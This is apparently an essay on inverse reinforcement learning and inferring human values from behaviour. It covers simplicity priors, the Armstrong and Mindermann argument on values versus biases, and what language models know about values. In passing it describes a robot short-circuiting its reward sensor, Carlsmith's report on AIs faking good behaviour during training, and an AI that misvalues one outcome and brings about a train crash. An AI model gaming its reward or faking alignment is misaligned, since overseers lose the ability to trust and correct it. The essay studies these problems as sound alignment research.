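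Under the noisy assumption with α fixed, small rewards mean inconsistent choices. A prior that pulls all Ana's rewards towards zero therefore treats her as likely to be nearly indifferent about everything. This is an assumption about how strongly she cares, and it has little to do with how complicated her values are.

Shehab and colleagues count a reward's changes or features instead of measuring its size. They allow a person's reward to change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse, because a program could explain any behaviour by assigning a different reward to each moment. One of their methods finds the reward function that fits the behaviour with the fewest changes. Another looks for a reward function that combines as few features as possible, and has to find those features itself. They cite Occam's razor and say that rewards are simple in many applications. These counts are closer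 to description length than a penalty on size is, but a single feature can still need a very long description. For example, "contains suffering" and "costs less than £2" each count as one feature, though the first takes far longer to describe.

### Simplicity in the choice of features

Maximum-entropy methods, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, usually put the simplicity somewhere else. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features that a researcher has chosen:

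R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + w_dφ_d(s, a)

For driving, the features might be speed, distance from the kerb and so on. The program looks for weights under which a simulated driver accumulates the same expected total of each feature as the human one. In the notation of *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), the condition is

E_human[Σ γ^t φ(s_t, a_t)] = E_simulated[Σ γ^t φ(s_t, a_t)]

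Where the totals leave the driver's behaviour open, the method keeps it as random as possible.

If total reward is a weighted sum of feature totals, two drivers with the same feature totals get the same reward, whatever the weights are. This is why the program in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* performs close to the expert's level even though it may never recover the expert's reward function. But the program needs the right features, and the guarantee covers only the task the expert demonstrated.

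Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that many earlier methods amount to finding the most probable reward under some prior. For the maximum-entropy method, the prior on the weights is uniform, yet any reward that isn't a weighted sum of the chosen features has a prior probability of zero, which no amount of data can change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that in practice the chosen features always leave something out. A simplicity prior instead gives a nonzero probability to every reward that a program can compute.

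Choi and Kim also measured how much the prior on the weights matters. They drew true weights from a Gaussian distribution, simulated an expert in grid worlds, and gave their program ten runs of 50 steps. They compared a uniform prior with the Gaussian prior that had generated the weights.

| Features | Error in the weights, uniform prior | Error in the weights, Gaussian prior | Performance lost, uniform prior | Performance lost, Gaussian prior |
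|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 4.45 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 576 | 13.87 | 2.40 | 1.06 | 0.40 |

With 36 features, the better prior cut the error in the weights by four-fifths but made no useful difference to performance, so most of that error was evidently harmless. With 576 features and only 500 steps of data, the better prior also reduced the loss in performance by more than half. The researchers tested the learned rewards in the same environments they had learned them from, where ambiguity does the least damage. A real learner also wouldn't know the true distribution of human values.

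### A third feature that costs 20 bits

Suppose reward A scores products by two features, price and size. Reward B adds a third, whether an animal suffered, and its description is 20 bits longer. Under a prior that halves a reward's weight for each additional bit of description, A starts 2^20 = 1,048,576 times as probable as B.

Now suppose that each time Ana chooses between products that differ in the third feature, her choice is twice as probable under B as under A. After n such choices, the odds for B over A are

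2^(−20) × 2^n = 2^(n − 20)

Twenty choices make the odds even, and thirty make them 1,024 to 1 for B. Only choices in which the third feature varies count towards n. If it varies in one purchase out of 50, the program has to observe about 1,000 purchases to reach even odds. If each relevant choice favoured B by 9 to 1, seven would be enough to pass even odds, but at 1.1 to 1 it would take 146.

If the third feature never varies, A and B give every choice the same probability, so after a million purchases of soap and rice the odds are still 2^20 to 1 for A. When Ana's shop starts selling eggs, a learner that acts on the most probable reward buys eggs from caged hens. A learner that averages over both rewards gives the hens' suffering about a millionth of the weight it has under B, so it also buys those eggs unless the stakes under B are enormous. The million purchases contain no evidence that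 Ana is indifferent to hens, and the learner's confidence comes entirely from the prior.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows formally that, for one environment and one starting point, even unlimited data from a noisy agent don't fully determine the reward. The reward can still vary in the way Cao and colleagues' formula describes, and it can take any value in situations that have zero probability under the agent's behaviour.

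A learner also can't tell whether a feature matters to the reward if that feature always varies together with another. Michaud and colleagues give the example of a program that watches a human driver. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the program might learn that braking is good when the light is on. Every record of a working car fits both this reward and one that depends on whether a pedestrian is in the road.

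They also found a case where a neural network learned the wrong rule. An agent in a small grid world had to reach a goal block, and the network learned to predict the reward from images taken before and after each move. The correct rule was to output 1 if the agent now covered a block that was visible before the move. The network instead learned to output 1 whenever no block was visible. The two rules agreed in training because the agent hid the only block by standing on it. When the researchers removed the block by hand, the network's output was close to 1, although the agent hadn't reached the block.

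The wrong rule needs one image and the correct rule needs two, so the wrong one is probably shorter, and a simplicity prior would have favoured it. The mistake may do no harm for a long time. In a second grid world with two blocks, agents trained on the wrong reward did almost as well as agents trained on the right one. But Michaud and colleagues note that if some object made all the blocks vanish, an agent trained on the wrong reward would go straight to it. The network also had an easier task than a value learner, because it trained on the true rewards and didn't have to infer them from behaviour.

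### How the representation decides what is simple

The 20-bit figure assumes that the learner already has a feature for animal suffering. If it has only camera images, the description may take millions of bits. At one bit of evidence per relevant choice, Ana would not live long enough to make the millions of choices needed to offset the prior's penalty.

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that value learning has been using a poor representation. He starts from what he calls the value generalization problem, which is that people care about far more than they ever have occasion to show. He doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had the chance to run away from one. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin wouldn't want one there, though they have never met. He concludes that human values can't be irreducibly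 complex, since people predict each other's so easily.

His explanation is that people want most things because of what those things lead to. Miriam wants a flu vaccine because she doesn't want the flu. He expresses this as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where V(o) is the total value of an outcome o to a person, r(o) is its value for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes to the expected value of another outcome x, given what she believes about causes. Say the flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and she thinks the vaccine lowers her risk from 30% to 10%. The impact of the vaccine is then −10 − (−30) = 20. If the injection itself is worth −5, the total is 15 and she gets vaccinated. If she learned that she was immune, the total would be −5 and she wouldn't bother.

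De Font-Reaulx argues that a single utility function loses this structure because it can rank being vaccinated above not being vaccinated but can't represent why Miriam ranks them that way. A program that observes her getting the vaccine may infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would then keep arranging injections for her after the flu had died out, and it would have no basis for predicting that she would avoid a coughing colleague.

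Which account is simpler depends on how much of Miriam's behaviour the program has observed. If the record contains only vaccinations, "likes being vaccinated" is shorter, since it needs one value and no information about causes. Suppose each value takes 20 bits to describe. Once the record also includes her washing her hands, airing rooms and avoiding coughing colleagues, a separate value for each of the four habits takes 80 bits, while "dislikes the flu" still takes 20. The flu account also needs the information that these habits prevent flu, but the program needs that information anyway to predict what will happen, so it shouldn't count towards the length of her values.

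The standard framework can represent this structure. A reward function can attach −100 to the flu and nothing to the vaccine, and the Q value of getting vaccinated will still be high because Q includes later rewards. De Font-Reaulx accepts that reinforcement learning with a model of the world has the basic tools. But the program can't determine from behaviour in one environment where to attach the reward. Cao and colleagues describe separating immediate from future rewards as the fundamental challenge of the field, and their free function v represents this freedom to move reward between the vaccine and the flu. Watching Miriam in a year without flu would resolve the ambiguity. Until then the program has to rely on a prior, and one that penalises each separate value will tend towards the better answer if the record covers enough of her habits.

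His argument is weaker against the complexity-of-value thesis itself. It shortens the list of things that people want as means to something else, but r(o) could still be long. He quotes Hume's observation that a man who exercises for his health, and wants health because sickness is painful, can't say why he hates pain. Yudkowsky claims that there are many such stopping points, and the formula doesn't limit their number. People's reaction to the scorpion is easy to predict because it threatens things nearly everyone values, but it is harder to predict whether a stranger would give up a year's income to keep her language alive.

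The structure could still help a learner with Ana's eggs. Suppose it has watched her pay for an injured stray cat's treatment, and this evidence already justifies the 20 bits needed to encode a value for animal suffering. If the learner also knows how hens live in cages, applying the same value to eggs adds few bits or none, and it can pick the free-range box before Ana has bought any eggs. A learner that stores a separate weight for each kind of product would have to encode a new weight for eggs from scratch.

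## Why simplicity cannot separate values from biases

So far, the learner has always assumed something about how a person's choices depend on what she wants, for example that she picks better actions more often. People's real mistakes are less regular than that. Suppose Ana picks salad when she orders her café lunch the evening before, but cake when she orders at the counter. She may want to eat healthily and give in to temptation at the counter, or she may want cake and order salad in advance because she likes to think of herself as a healthy eater. A learner that doesn't know which of her choices are mistakes has to infer her mistakes and her values together.

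Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a simplicity prior can't separate a person's values from their biases, even if the learner knows exactly what that person would do in every situation. Their argument is part proof and part conjecture.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, which is a complete rule for what she does in every situation. The planner contains all her rationality and all her biases. If π is her actual policy, a pair (p, R) fits her when

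p(R) = π

They assume that the learner already knows π perfectly, so it has nothing more to learn by watching her.

Any reward function fits any policy π under some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. Even a reward of one point each time Ana stubs her toe fits π under such a planner. Observing someone in more environments often reduces ordinary reward ambiguity, but it need not reduce this kind, because the planner can output the observed behaviour in the new environments too. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this ambiguity as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

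All five pairs in the table fit Ana's lunches. The last two columns show the orders an assistant would place for her if it maximised the reward in that row.

| Pair | Reward | Planner | Order for tomorrow | Order at the counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | salad 1, cake 0 | best option when ordering ahead, cake at the counter | salad | salad |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | does what Ana does, whatever the reward | either | either |
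| Greedy | 1 for whatever Ana does, 0 for anything else | highest immediate reward | salad | cake |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for whatever Ana does, 0 for anything else | lowest immediate reward | cake | salad |
| Reversed sensible | salad −1, cake 0 | worst option when ordering ahead, cake at the counter | cake | cake |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. Under the indifferent pair, Ana wants nothing and just happens to act as she does. Under the greedy pair, she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does, including every slip. Under the anti-greedy pair, she hates everything she does and always picks the worst option. Each pair can describe anyone's behaviour, so we learn nothing about Ana in particular from them.

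"Sensible" here means only that most people would accept the explanation. Someone who thinks the evening order is the mistake would call a different pair sensible.

### The half-maximal regret bound

If every reward function is possible, an assistant might hedge by choosing actions that are tolerable under all of them. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a limit on how well this can work for agents whose reward signal may be wrong. In one of its examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The robot could bake cakes instead, but if any error is possible, the reading for cakes might be the false one.

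They measure failure by regret, which is the reward an agent misses by not acting as well as possible. Suppose the assistant orders ten lunches for Ana, and each is worth between 0 and 1. Under one reward function, salad is worth 1 and cake 0. Under its mirror image, salad is worth 0 and cake 1. If the assistant orders x salads, then

- its regret under the first reward function is 10 − x
- its regret under the mirror image is x.

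The two regrets add up to 10, so one of them is at least 5. The worst possible regret is 10, which the assistant would reach by ordering ten of the wrong thing. So whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible.

The general proof works the same way. For any reward R with values between 0 and 1, the mirror image 1 − R is also a possible reward. Over t steps, the totals that an agent earns under the two always add up to t. If M is the most that anyone could earn under R, and m the least, the most that anyone could earn under the mirror image is t − m. An agent that earns G under R therefore has regrets of

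M − G under R, and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m under the mirror image.

These add up to M − m, so the larger is at least half of M − m. If we choose the R that makes M − m greatest, then M − m is the largest regret any agent could have.

In Everitt and colleagues' result, an unknown error stands between the true reward and the signal the agent observes. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to planners by replacing that error with an unknown planner, which stands between the true reward and the behaviour the learner observes. The bound describes the worst case but doesn't imply that it is likely. To estimate how likely it is, a learner needs a prior over planners and rewards, and a simplicity prior is the obvious candidate.

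### Why the degenerate pairs are short

Let n be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs any pair that fits Ana. The proof that the indifferent pair is nearly as short takes four steps:

1. A program that has a fitting pair can produce her policy π by running the planner on the reward. The extra instruction takes some fixed number of bits, a.
2. A program that has π can produce the indifferent pair by adding "ignore the reward and do this" and a reward of zero everywhere. That takes another fixed number of bits, b.
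3. So the indifferent pair needs at most n + a + b bits.
4. The indifferent pair also fits Ana, so it needs at least n bits.

For the greedy pair, the program's second step instead adds "the reward is 1 if the action is the one π picks, and 0 otherwise" and "choose the action with the highest immediate reward", which is a simple loop in most programming languages. For the anti-greedy pair, it also changes two signs. These additions don't depend on how complicated Ana is. If the shortest pair takes a billion bits and the additions take 500, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,000,500 bits.

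Reversing a sensible pair is even easier. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner as the planner that does with any reward what the original would do with the opposite reward:

(−p)(R) = p(−R)

It follows that (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the reversed pair fits whenever the original does. Adding two minus signs to a program for the original pair gives a program for the reversed pair. Since a second reversal restores the original, the shortest programs for the two pairs differ in length by at most the code needed for those signs.

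The two pairs may be almost equally complex. If a planner searches for the option with the highest score, its negative searches for the option with the lowest, and "lowest" is about as long as "highest". A learner that gave the two pairs equal weight and averaged their rewards would get R/2 − R/2 = 0 for every action, so it would rank salad, cake and every other option equally. If the language made the reversed pair ten bits longer, the prior would favour the sensible pair by 1,024 to 1, but another language could favour the reversed pair by as much. Ana's behaviour could never change these odds, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

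Other kinds of simplicity have the same problem. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones would not help, because the indifferent pair runs about as fast as π itself. Penalising only the reward's length would favour a reward of zero, which is as short as a reward can be, and penalising only the planner's length would favour the greedy pair. Some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward should be about equally long. This would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but someone could still satisfy this requirement by treating Ana as indifferent in some situations and greedy in others, which allows any division of length between planner and reward.

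### How much the constant matters

The proof depends on the programming language, because an odd enough language could encode the sensible pair as a single 0 and give every other pair an enormously long encoding. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "c-reasonable" language, in which the conversions from any pair to the degenerate and reversed ones add at most c bits. Their results follow almost immediately from this assumption, so it is fair to object that the assumption already contains much of the conclusion.

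This assumption does have content. In any general-purpose language, a fixed program can do these conversions for everyone, so some value of c always exists, but its size is an open question. Armstrong and Mindermann say only that it should feel intuitively low. The conversions take a few lines of code in ordinary languages. A language that made them very long but kept sensible pairs short would already contain a lot of information about which human choices are mistakes.

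However, even a small c matters a lot under a simplicity prior. If the sensible pair is the shortest and a degenerate pair is 500 bits longer, the prior favours the sensible pair by about 10^150 to 1. So proving that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest doesn't prove that a learner would choose them. It would choose them over the sensible pair only if the sensible pair were longer.

In the reviews NeurIPS published online for *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), one reviewer objected that the constant in the draft's theorems could be large. The number of pairs that count as nearly the simplest grows exponentially with that constant, so being one of them might mean little. The reviewer also said the draft assumed, without enough justification, that a person's biases are complex even for someone who knows her policy. After reading the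 rebuttal, the reviewer found this assumption convincing and raised the paper's score, but still saw little new in the regret result, which Everitt and colleagues had already proved, and considered the argument about simplicity the main contribution.

Another reviewer objected that the paper makes strong claims about human behaviour without any experiment on people. This objection does not affect the proofs, which apply to any policy, but it is reasonable when applied to the claim that sensible pairs are long, because that claim is about people.

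### Whether the sensible pair is longer

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that no sensible pair is close to the shortest. They don't offer a proof, partly because nobody has formally defined "sensible". They think such a definition would probably solve the whole problem.

They first argue that a sensible pair contains a lot of information. People's biases are systematic and have specific strengths. In one well-known experiment, people looked at the last digits of their social security numbers, and these digits then influenced how much they would pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's biases has to include its strength in each case.

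But most of this information is already in the policy. If irrelevant digits raise what Ana will pay for chocolate by a third, every pair that fits her behaviour has to reproduce that effect. A sensible pair adds only the judgement that the digits mislead her, whereas the taste of the chocolate is a good reason to pay more. A short rule might supply many such judgements. Even if human behaviour takes billions of bits to describe, the sensible pair may still be the shortest description of it.

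Armstrong and Mindermann recognise that the conjecture needs information beyond what the policy contains, and they argue that there is plenty of it. People disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently in a 1984 study. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a famous puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People even assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. Choosing one set of verdicts therefore requires choosing a culture, a person and perhaps the occasion on which that person is asked.

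This is better evidence, but it doesn't settle how much longer a sensible pair is. Suppose sensible people disagree about whether each of 1,000 influences on Ana's choices is a bias. Specifying one full set of yes-or-no verdicts takes 1,000 bits. If every combination were acceptable, there would be 2^1000 sensible pairs, and their combined weight would exactly make up for the extra 1,000 bits. The disagreement therefore counts fully against simplicity only if the learner has to find one particular set of verdicts, and counts for less if many sets are acceptable.

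It also matters whether people work by planning for a reward. If one part of Ana's brain stored what she wants and another planned how to get it, the shortest program for her behaviour might well be divided the same way. But brains are probably not divided so neatly, so the shortest program more likely describes her nerve cells and how they learn, without any component we could call her reward. A learner would then need additional information to extract her values. This is a guess about brains, which the proofs neither support nor contradict.

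### Thousands of years of failed attempts

The last argument for the conjecture is historical. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that human rationality has been a major subject for thousands of years, yet nobody has found a simple way to get from behaviour to a sensible pair. They call this failure "indicative — though not a proof" of the difficulties. Philosophers have proposed methods such as reflective equilibrium, but these leave a lot open and remain disputed. Economists have inferred preferences from choices by assuming that people are rational, which often works well enough. The assumption fails when people miss a goal they could have reached, since missing it doesn't mean they wanted to.

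This resembles the argument from history about moral theories, but the question is different. A moral philosopher who asks whether pleasure is the only good wants to know what is valuable, while someone looking for a sensible pair wants to know which of Ana's choices express her values and which are errors. Ana's values might fit into one sentence, such as "I want to be healthy", while her errors take volumes to describe, or her values might take very long to describe while her errors are few. So philosophers' failure to agree on a moral theory is not evidence for this conjecture, and the conjecture, if true, doesn't show that values are complex.

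"Thousands of years" also makes the failure sound like stronger evidence than it is. Armstrong and Mindermann mention that researchers discovered many cognitive biases only recently, and nobody could have written a rule that separates values from biases before knowing what most of the biases were. Nobody has ever had a complete policy to work from, either. Economists and philosophers mostly wanted theories that people could understand and use, whereas the simplicity prior covers every program, including short ones that nobody would think of. And if there is no definite answer to what Ana "really" wants at the café counter, people would fail to find one no matter how short the sensible pairs were.

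If the conjecture were false, the degenerate pairs would be a smaller worry, because a simplicity prior might favour a sensible pair over all of them. The result about reversed pairs would still hold. However short the sensible pair is, a pair with the opposite reward is nearly as short and fits equally well.

### Comparison with physics

The same argument could be applied to physics. A full history of the universe fits the usual laws and some starting conditions, but it also fits a law that lists everything that happens. Physicists aren't troubled by this, which might suggest that the argument proves too much.

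*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a short follow-up to the paper, explains why this problem is worse for preferences than for physics. It gives the example of a theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour either theory, but this hardly matters, because engineers would get the same results with both. Two accounts of Ana's preferences can also predict exactly the same behaviour, but an AI will order her a different lunch depending on which account it acts on.

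A commenter on the essay gives a more troubling example. An AI might infer that someone drinks coffee only because she can't wake up without it, and that she would prefer to drink less. It might similarly infer that people really want heroin, because those who try it behave as if they want more, and that not trying it is a mistake. Each inference combines a set of preferences with a theory of human error, and each fits the observed behaviour.

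Physicists sometimes need to separate laws from starting conditions, for instance to work out what would have happened if a bridge had been heavier, but they can often test this by building a heavier bridge. Ana's full policy already includes what she would do in every situation, so no further experiment on her behaviour could distinguish the pairs.

### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

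People judge each other's values and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Since the proofs apply to people as well as machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions. One is that people usually do better than the worst they could do, which is enough to exclude the anti-greedy pair and many reversed ones. Another is that nobody's deepest wish is to do exactly what they do, which excludes the greedy pair. Each takes few bits to state, but there may be many more pairs to exclude, such as one that is sensible about food and reversed about money.

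Asking Ana which choice was the mistake doesn't settle the question, because her answer is also part of her behaviour. If she says at three o'clock that she wishes she had eaten the salad, the reversed pair predicts the same words, but as a lie or another error. To use her words as evidence, the learner has to assume that people mostly mean what they say and mostly know what they want. These assumptions are sensible, but they are normative too.

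Armstrong and Mindermann's own example of such an assumption concerns what happens inside a person. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a strong hand. Only one unlikely hand could beat her, but Bob is playing as if he has it. She calls. Either she wants the money and thinks she will win, or she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and thinks she will lose. Her reward in one case is the exact negative of her reward in the other. But suppose we could read the program she follows:

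- In one program, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and calls if it is above one half.
- In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour, and calls if it is below one half.

The first program looks like it belongs to someone who wants money, and the second to someone who wants Bob. So how a person reaches a decision can be evidence about her values even when the decision itself isn't. Keswani and colleagues had a similar reason for asking people how they choose between kidney patients. But this interpretation of Alice's programs assumes that a variable with a name like "chance of winning" means what its name suggests. Nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain this way, and a learner would need further assumptions to do so.

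A learner that can influence people also needs assumptions about influence. If an advertisement makes Ana buy cake every day, her policy includes her response to it. One planner-reward pair that fits this policy implies that the advertisement helped her get what she wanted, while another implies that it overrode her wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting someone in a situation where she acts badly by the standard of her own reward. An AI can't apply this definition until it has settled on a pair. They also note that the definition has an uncomfortable consequence, because an AI that fully served an irrational person's reward would often do best by taking decisions away from her.

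The AI researcher Paul Christiano had reached a similar view in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and thought that even then nobody knew how to find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. In most of machine learning, a more accurate model is a better one, but a learner meant to do better than Ana also needs a model of her errors, so that it knows which parts of her behaviour to leave out. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair."

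He is less hopeful than Armstrong and Mindermann about finding a short set of assumptions. He doubts that a model of human imperfections would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. He thinks simple error models work for narrow tasks where people are close to rational, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city. He also thinks a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would most likely be something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone wants the learner to find.

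### Learning people's biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a program could learn the planner from data with only a few assumptions. They describe a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. A program that wrongly attributes the missed deadline to a preference for short-term rewards may conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

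In the experiments, simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had a reward or a penalty. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or prone to temptation, and each type also had a version that acted somewhat randomly. The program learned from 8,000 demonstrations and represented the planner as a neural network. Every version of the program assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. It also needed an assumption to exclude reversed pairs, and the researchers tried two. Either the program was given the true rewards in 7,000 of the tasks, or its network began as a nearly perfect planner and then adjusted to the person.

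The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that an agent earned by acting on the program's inferences. The last two columns are for a simulated person who, like Ana at the counter, doesn't foresee giving in to temptation.

| What the program assumed | Reward earned, average of 12 types | Reward earned, tempted person | Tempted person's moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person plans perfectly | 67.0% | 86.4% | 60.1% |
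| Person picks better actions more often | 79.7% | 74.4% | 59.4% |
| Rewards known in some tasks | 89.5% | 91.1% | 58.6% |
| Planner starts out nearly perfect | 86.4% | 87.5% | 61.8% |
| Neither of these | 2.6% | 2.6% | 71.1% |

The program in the bottom row predicted the person's moves in new grids best, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs would lead us to expect this failure, and the result is good evidence that it can happen in practice. The result doesn't test their conjecture, because which planners a neural network tends to learn is only loosely related to description length.

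The other rows are more encouraging, because with either extra assumption the program did better on average than one that assumed perfect planning or simple noise. But the neural network itself reduced performance. When the person planned perfectly, a program with an exact planner earned 98.1%, while the one that had learned from known rewards earned 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that learners will need something between fixed models of bias and learning everything from data. They also admit that people may have different biases in different tasks, which would violate the assumption all their versions rely on. The researchers knew the rewards they trained on because they had created them. For a real person like Ana, someone would have to be sure what she wanted in several thousand cases.

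If a learner knows someone's bias, the bias can help reveal what that person values. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie beyond a dangerous hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her choice doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the one she likes better. Similarly, temptation at the counter could reveal which cake Ana likes best, if the learner knows that temptation is driving her choice.

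### Work since 2024

Knowing the bias isn't always enough, though. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies people who give too much weight to what is immediately available, a standard explanation of choices like Ana's. It finds that even if the learner knows she discounts the future this way, her behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about her reward to determine what would be best for her. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies exactly which errors a learner can tolerate in several standard models of behaviour. Such results help researchers judge whether a given assumption is safe, but can't provide the assumption itself.

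*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines one wrong assumption. People may judge a situation by what it is likely to lead to, while the learner assumes they are judging the situation itself, like a program that infers that Miriam enjoys vaccinations. In a simple example, even a slight confusion of this kind produces severe misalignment. According to the paper, future systems may separate means from ends, but probably not perfectly.

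Economists have looked for assumptions that would determine the reward completely. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2026 assumption that some known way of acting has an average reward of zero in every situation. For Ana, this might be picking from the menu at random. The assumption fixes the zero point of her rewards, but it works only if the learner already knows how her choices depend on them, so it doesn't help when the planner is unknown.

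*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites Armstrong and Mindermann for the claim that preferences can't be inferred from behaviour alone, which is accurate if "alone" means without any assumption about the planner. The paper's own results concern a learner that has got nearly everything right. If a world has finitely many outcomes and people consider none of them perfect, an AI whose values differ from theirs about a single outcome can still bring about the worst one. In the paper's example, a railway junction has two switches and four possible settings. The AI agrees with people about three of the settings but gives the highest score to the one that makes two trains crash.

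Cross and colleagues prove that such a value function can exist, not that training is likely to produce it. But a learner that relies on normative assumptions faces the same danger. Its assumptions could lead it to interpret nearly all of Ana's choices correctly, and a powerful AI might still do great harm if those assumptions led it to mistake one serious error for something she wants.

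## What language models' knowledge of human values shows

Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs are about a learner that has only a person's behaviour and a simplicity prior. A language model has much more to learn from, because its developers train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text in which people explain what they want, which choices they regret and why they disapprove of other people.

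Training penalises a language model by −log₂ p bits at each word, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose a story reads "She put the eggs back when she saw that the hens lived in", and the next word is "cages". The penalty is 10 bits if the model gave "cages" a probability of 1 in 1,024, and 3 bits if it gave 1 in 8. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total penalty. The model predicts better if its parameters reflect the fact that some shoppers care about hens, even though nobody programs this in.

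The model can therefore estimate what Ana wants before she has bought anything. Suppose it estimates a one in ten chance that a shopper minds caged eggs, or odds of 9 to 1 against. As before, each free-range choice multiplies the odds that she minds by nine. After Ana's first free-range box, she is as likely to mind as not, and after her second, she is nine times as likely to mind as not.

The text also contains many of the normative assumptions that behaviour can't supply. People write "I shouldn't have had the cake" far more often than "I shouldn't have planned to eat salad", so a model can learn that most people would call eating the cake the mistake. Someone still has to decide that the learner should interpret Ana the way people usually interpret each other.

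### Long to describe, short to point to

Let V be an account of someone's values, M a trained language model, and K(V | M) the conditional description length of V, which counts only what a program must add to M to produce V. Then

K(V) ≤ K(M) + K(V | M) + c

where c is a small constant for joining the two programs. So V can be very long even if K(V | M) is tiny.

Suppose a program that recognises animal suffering takes ten million bits to write from scratch. If the shopping assistant already contains a model that can recognise such suffering, the instruction "Avoid products that made animals suffer" may be enough. The instruction has 39 characters, which is about 40 bits at Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter. If a shopper's choice of a free-range product is 9 times as likely under this instruction as under a rival explanation, the choice provides log₂ 9, or about 3.2, bits of evidence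 for the instruction.

| What the learner starts with | Penalty for the exception about animals | Free-range choices needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000,000 bits | more than 3 million |
| A model that can recognise animal suffering | 40 bits | 13 |
| A model that also expects one shopper in ten to mind | 3.2 bits | 1 |

The figure of ten million bits is invented, but any large number gives the same pattern. Ana's values are equally complex in all three rows. The practical question becomes how much a learner must add to what its model already represents, rather than how long a description of her values is.

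Carlsmith makes similar estimates in a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training. He supposes that a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 such concepts, so each takes about a million parameters on average. Pointing to a concept that the model already has should take far fewer parameters, because 50 bits would be enough to give each concept its own label even if there were 2^50 of them. He doubts that a model that already represents both concepts needs many more parameters to pursue wabi-sabi, the Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty, than to pursue pleasure.

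A short pointer can still pick out the wrong goal. Suppose "what is good for Ana" takes 20 bits to specify and "what Ana will approve of when she sees it" takes 12. A simplicity prior then favours approval by 2^8, or 256 to 1. If both had taken ten million more bits without the model, the odds would have been the same, because they depend only on the difference in length. A better model can therefore make every goal easier to specify without making the right one more likely relative to the alternatives. Evidence that distinguishes the two goals does help, such as a product that Ana likes in the shop but regrets buying when she gets home.

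### Barnett's argument and the replies

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had weakened an earlier claim by researchers at MIRI. As he describes it, they claimed it would be hard to produce a function that rates how good any outcome is about as reliably as an ordinary person could. He distinguishes this from the claim that an advanced AI would fail to understand human values, which he doesn't attribute to them. People must be able to use the function and trust its output, whereas an AI that merely understands values might be no help, since it could lie or stay silent.

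Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on the way to such a function. It usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what people meant instead of what they literally said. He expected that people could ask a later model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the function. Someone would still have to make a powerful AI care about maximising that function, and Barnett didn't claim that GPT-4 cared.

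He quotes several MIRI texts as evidence of the earlier view. In a 2016 paper on value learning, Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task." In a 2017 talk, Soares used a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia* as an example, in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this fairly realistic for a fictional AI and treated choosing the right objective as a separate task from making the AI pursue it.

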